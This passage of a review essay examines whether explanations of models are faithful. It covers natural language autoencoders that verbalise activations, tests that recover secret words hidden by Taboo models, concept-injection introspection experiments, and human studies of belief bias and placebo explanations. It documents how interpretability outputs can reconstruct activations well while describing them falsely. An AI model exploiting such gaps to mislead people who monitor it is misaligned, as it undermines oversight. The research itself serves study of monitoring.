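NLAs also require a lot of compute. An NLA generates up to about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining all of even a single transcript becomes impractical beyond roughly ten thousand tokens, and someone has to choose which words to examine.

### What a good reconstruction proves

An NLA could reconstruct activations perfectly from false descriptions. If it had only two activations to describe, one from a text about dogs and one from a recipe, the verbaliser could write "a recipe" for the first and "a text about dogs" for the second, and the reconstructor could learn to swap them back. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

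Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method, found that explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this as a sign that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good. Simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise describes reconstructions that depend on the wording of false claims.

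The Alignment Forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this with a randomised-prior control. It trained natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on Qwen2.5-7B and changed only the instructions for Claude's summaries between versions. In one version, Claude had to make every statement about the passage false.

| Claude's summaries | Variance explained at the start | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims at the start | Plausible claims at the end |
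|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even the normal NLA became less truthful as its reconstructions improved. Training did remove useless text. When every summary initially ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared within the first 12% of the main training, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

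The false summaries were partly true, which probably explains part of the result. Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the passage correctly, and an NLA trained only on the final paragraph, which contains them, reached 0.67. The model was also small and its training data limited. For Opus 4.6, the post cites Anthropic's figures that 64% of claims about themes, 28% about names and 24% about details were correct, with a lower fraction of variance explained, 0.61. This supports the main point, because the descriptions were more accurate even though the reconstruction was worse.

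A high reconstruction score shows that the text varies with the activation and preserves much of what distinguishes it from others. It doesn't show which words carry that information, whether they mean what they appear to mean, or whether the target model uses the information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the information was hidden in the exact wording by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information doesn't depend on exact wording. But a false explanation could also pass this test, because one that used "a recipe" to stand for dogs would still do so in French.

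As with the oracles, planted secrets make a better test. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to Taboo models they had not been trained on, and the explanations contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the Taboo model's and had an NLA describe the difference. The subtraction should cancel much of what comes from the prompt, since both models receive the same one. The resulting descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models.

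In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B about a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. Qwen usually answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself. This suggests that the activations contain information the model doesn't give when asked. The verbaliser may also have learned to mention such details from the summaries it was first trained on. One could check this by training another copy of Qwen to write the same summaries from the text.

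Scores on a harder question, whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, stopped improving after the first fifth of the main training, and changes to the method didn't raise them. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which NLAs and several other methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. In Bazzani and Mossing's own tests, scores for mathematical reasoning and for the period of a book fell later in training while the reconstructions kept improving. A brief final stage that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions more accurate, but when they used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

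### A word placed in the model's reply

Researchers can also ask a model to describe a change to its own activations, without a separate verbaliser. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) told two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, that a researcher might inject a "thought" into them. They then added a direction for one of 821 concepts, such as bread, to the model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. When nothing was injected, neither model reported a thought in any trial (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

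When the models detected an injection but named the wrong concept, their guesses had little relation to the injected concept. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, at 74.8% for Qwen and 21.3% for Llama. Other wrong guesses also tended to be common, pleasant, concrete things. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but don't have reliable access to what it is.

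They tested this by priming the model. Its scripted reply to the explanation, which came before the question, was normally "Ok," but in the primed version it was the injected concept, such as "Bread." For each rate, the table gives the results at the layer where it rose most.

| Model | Detected an injection, unprimed | Detected an injection, primed | Named the right concept, unprimed | Named the right concept, primed |
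|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 22.7% | 34.1% | 6.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.7% | 36.5% | 8.1% | 17.4% |

The word roughly quadrupled Qwen's rate of correct identification and doubled Llama's, while detection rose by half in Qwen and a quarter in Llama. Llama's gains were close in percentage points, 9.3 for identification and 7.8 for detection, but identification gained more than detection at every layer in both models. A reader who saw only the answer "bread" would credit the model with reading its own activations, even though the word was already in the text it was given.

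The primed word was always the injected one, so a model that detected an anomaly and then repeated the primed word would be right every time. Priming with "Bread." while injecting the direction for "ocean" would show which word the model reports.

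## Readers who judge explanations by what they already believe

Many readers who can't check an explanation against the model judge it by whether it sounds right. Psychologists call this belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by prior belief instead of by its logic. If all birds are animals and no animals can fly, it follows that no birds can fly. People call this argument invalid more often than the same argument about cats, because they know that birds fly.

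### A ranking that reverses

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, tested whether this bias distorts comparisons between explanation methods. Their models answered questions by picking words from a Wikipedia passage. One model was usually right. They trained another to follow an absurd rule: return the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word.

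In the first task, 123 crowdworkers predicted a model's answer and then saw its actual answer. Some also saw the ten words that scored highest under plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. Some passages contained a distractor sentence, which leads such models, but not people, to wrong answers. The table shows how often participants correctly predicted the model's answer.

| Model and passages | No explanation | Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
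|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, ordinary | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Good model, distractors | 38% | 49% | 52% |
| Absurd rule, ordinary | 16% | 69% | 58% |
| Absurd rule, distractors | 12% | 72% | 63% |

Researchers who tested only the good model on ordinary passages, as most earlier studies had done, would choose Integrated Gradients. For the model with the absurd rule, plain gradients were better by 11 and 9 points. When participants had no explanation for that model on ordinary passages, they predicted the correct answer 48% of the time, three times as often as they predicted the answer it actually gave. They did this even though they saw the model's answer after every question.

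In the second task, 48 crowdworkers saw explanations from two models side by side and chose the model that would do better in practice. When one model was good and the other followed the absurd rule, they chose correctly 89% of the time with gradients and 95% with Integrated Gradients, a difference that wasn't significant. When the researchers replaced the absurd model with a mediocre one, accuracy was 85% with gradients but only 52% with Integrated Gradients, about the same as guessing.

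So the ranking depends on whether readers can do the task using only their own beliefs, and it doesn't show which method is more faithful. In the harder comparison, half of the comments on Integrated Gradients were complaints about irrelevant words, but a faithful explanation of a mediocre model may have to highlight such words. González and colleagues leave that possibility open.

### Doctors, students and butterflies

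*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) varied separately whether an explanation was faithful and whether it agreed with what the reader knew. The researchers asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend various image classifiers. Each explanation had a heat map, which marked either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant part, and a faithfulness score that was either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95). The researchers invented the models, maps and scores, and told participants that every model was 97% accurate.

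One task was to distinguish pneumonia from a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, which the doctors could do and the students mostly couldn't. Ratings ran from −2 (reject the model) to 2 (recommend it). The table shows how much the average rating rose with each change.

| Change in the explanation | Students | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Map marks the relevant area, high faithfulness score | 0.23 | 1.81 |
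| Map marks the relevant area, low faithfulness score | 0.00 | 1.11 |
| Faithfulness score rises, relevant area marked | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Faithfulness score rises, irrelevant area marked | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Knowledge of the subject, rather than medical training itself, seems to cause the difference. In another task, the researchers taught only the students to tell male monarch butterflies from female ones. This time the students' ratings depended on what the map marked, while the doctors' ratings hardly did.

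Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on agreement with prior knowledge, while laypeople correctly base theirs on faithfulness. The evidence for laypeople is weak, since only one of their four comparisons was significant. It's also debatable whether laypeople were correct to trust a model on this basis, because a model can be bad even when the map describes it accurately. The doctors were therefore right to reject a model when an accurate map showed it relying on the wrong part of the lung.

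Their mistake is in the table's second row. When the faithfulness score was very low, the map was almost no evidence about the model, yet a map that marked the right area still raised the doctors' rating by 1.11. One doctor reported checking "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy", which an unfaithful map can't show. The doctors may not have ignored the score completely. The rise of 0.82 had a *p*-value of 0.0026, which only narrowly misses the threshold of about 0.0014 that a correction for 36 tests gives. (The paper prints this threshold as 0.0001, apparently by mistake.)

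### Faults that nobody mentioned

People often use explanations to look for faults they don't yet know about. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted such faults by adding a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the same feature to images from other classes made the model choose the planted class more than 85% of the time.

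In a user study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible faults. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores for concepts, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
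|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who were warned and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. Concept scores worked only for visible faults, because TCAV struggled to detect the blurred background even when the researchers tested for it directly. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for a fault the user doesn't know about. The median ratings are slightly more favourable to SmoothGrad and TCAV. Without a warning, people using either method gave the faulty model a 3, one point below the sound one, while people with only the predictions rated both the same. But 3 is the middle of the scale and wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from deploying the model.

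Warnings can also lead people to find faults that aren't there. The researchers compared heat maps with an ideal map that marked only the planted signal. For dog photographs with a tag, the similarity of plain gradient maps to this ideal was 0.71 for the faulty model and 0.76 for a sound model that ignored the tag, so someone looking for the tag would find it in both models' maps.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown faults. But it proposes a way to score explanation methods, and readers may not notice when a method's explanations differ between sound and faulty models.

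### Counsellors who disagreed with the model

Prior beliefs can also affect real decisions. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with 156 counsellors at a European public employment service. A model predicted whether newly unemployed people would stay out of work for a year or more, and counsellors could keep or change its assessment. Counsellors in three of the six job centres also saw the six features that most influenced the prediction, according to SHAP.

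The researchers inferred the counsellors' beliefs from how those who saw no explanations changed the model's assessments. These counsellors tended to lower the assessed risk for people with a college education, whereas the model associated college with higher risk. The analysis covered 5,728 cases that the model had classed as high risk. Explanations lowered the accuracy of the final decision by 3.5 percentage points when college wasn't among the six features, and by a further 10.4 points when it was. Most of the further loss came from cases where counsellors changed the model's assessment.

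The experiment included only six job centres, so differences between the centres could account for some of this. Conflicts made decisions worse in this experiment, but Wan and colleagues point out that they could improve decisions if counsellors know something useful that the model doesn't.

Agreement had a different effect, adding to the confidence counsellors gained from seeing an explanation. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, compared cases in which at least four of the six features matched the counsellors' strong beliefs with cases in which none did. Seeing the explanation raised confidence by 0.284 points more in the matching cases, on a five-point scale. The difference shrank to 0.028 when the comparison group included cases with one or two matches, so the effect is clear only when cases with many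 matches are compared with cases that have none.

*What's the Difference?* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in people who used AI to check their own diagnosis. Their confidence rose when the AI agreed with them and barely fell when it disagreed. They still adopted the AI's suggestion in 148 of 324 such disagreements. Those who switched became slightly more confident, which offset much of the fall among those who didn't.

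Confirmation bias doesn't explain every case in which people approve of an explanation that doesn't help them. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) studied conflicting explanations that people found useful even though they didn't improve accuracy. The researchers suspected that readers were picking out the parts they already agreed with, but found no strong evidence of this beyond a general tendency to stick with first decisions.

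### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation looks like a real one but contains no information about the model. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) used one in an experiment with 796 people. The placebo was a bar chart of random importance scores in the same style as the real charts. Participants compared explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and chose the one they thought was more accurate.

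With the larger of two sets of features, people who saw SHAP charts were right 69.5% of the time. People who saw the placebo were right 60.2% of the time, rather than the 50% expected from guessing, so the real advantage of the charts was only about 9 points. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with no useful information chose whichever model had the lower displayed error, although the instructions told them not to rely on that alone. This strategy would be right in six of the ten comparisons with the larger set and five with the smaller set, where the placebo group scored 49.5%.

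*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that comparing an explanation with no explanation is a flawed test, since almost any explanation that isn't obviously false may make users more satisfied. But in a study described in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), placebo explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had written them.

Placebo controls matter more now that language models turn numerical explanations into fluent prose. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had two language models describe SHAP scores for a model that predicted a household's electricity use. The descriptions did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. Using a placebo control, the researchers attributed an increase in confidence to the presence of text, not its content. When the inputs were unlike the training data, the descriptions made readers less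 likely to flag unreliable predictions.

The "readers" in that experiment were the same two language models, so it is only indirect evidence about people. Studies with human participants give some direct evidence. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), text explanations misled people without AI experience more than other kinds did. When these people were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer 73.3% of the time with text explanations, compared with 40.2% across all kinds of explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), many participants took ChatGPT's justifications as somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, although three who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed.

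### How much approval proves

If readers judge an explanation by the same expectations that shaped it, their approval is not independent evidence. Suppose a diagnostic model is equally likely to rely on the lung or on a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray. A heat-map method marks the lung 90% of the time if the model relies on the lung and 20% if it relies on the tag. A doctor approves whenever the map marks the lung. Her approval raises the probability that the model relies on the lung from 50% to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.20), or 82%.

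Now suppose the method also uses doctors' expectations as a prior, so that it marks the lung 95% of the time when the model relies on the lung and 85% when the model relies on the tag. Doctors will approve more often, but an approval raises the probability that the model relies on the lung to only 53%. Asking a second doctor with the same expectations about the same map adds almost no evidence, because she will approve for the same reason.

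Disapproval is still useful in this example. The map misses the lung 5% of the time if the model relies on the lung and 15% if it relies on the tag, so a missed lung raises the probability that the model relies on the tag from 50% to 75%. An explanation that experts dislike despite a prior that favours their view therefore deserves particular attention.

Finding faults also requires expert knowledge. Adebayo and colleagues note that it takes domain expertise to decide that a signal is spurious, since no one can tell from the data alone that a hospital tag has no medical meaning. Explanations can also move people away from their beliefs, as they did for the model with the absurd rule. Researchers should therefore establish that an explanation is faithful before asking experts whether the model's reasons are good.

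### Tests that belief alone can't pass

One way to separate what readers have learned about a model from what they already knew is to ask them to predict its mistakes. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who knows the subject can ignore the explanation, predict that the model will always be correct, and score 90%. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) avoided this in a task with huskies and wolves by choosing examples so that the model was right on half of them. Readers who use only prior knowledge then score 50%, and any higher score has to come from what they have learned about the model.

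That study also found that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions. A method could therefore do better than placebo explanations and still be no better than giving no explanation, so a good experiment needs both a placebo group and a group without explanations.

The same approach works for explanations that language models give of their own decisions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict those decisions with and without the explanations. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The test also exposed misleading explanations. In one dilemma about pedestrians, swapping their genders led a model to make a decision that contradicted the reasons it had given.

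Another option is to use a task that nobody has prior beliefs about. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify artificial time series. The highlighted regions overlapped the true ones by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Predictions were worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Participants' ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, so asking people whether an explanation helped is least informative when the explanation is wrong. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern, so accurate prediction doesn't prove understanding either.

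For real tasks, the experts who supplied the prior should at least not be the judges. Colleagues from the same field may not be suitable either, since they probably share the same expectations. A stricter design would give judges unlabelled explanations, some made with the experts' prior and some with a shuffled one. The judges would rate each explanation and use it to predict the model's answers on a balanced set of successes and failures. If explanations made with the experts' prior get higher ratings but don't lead to better predictions, the prior has made them more convincing without making them more informative about the model.
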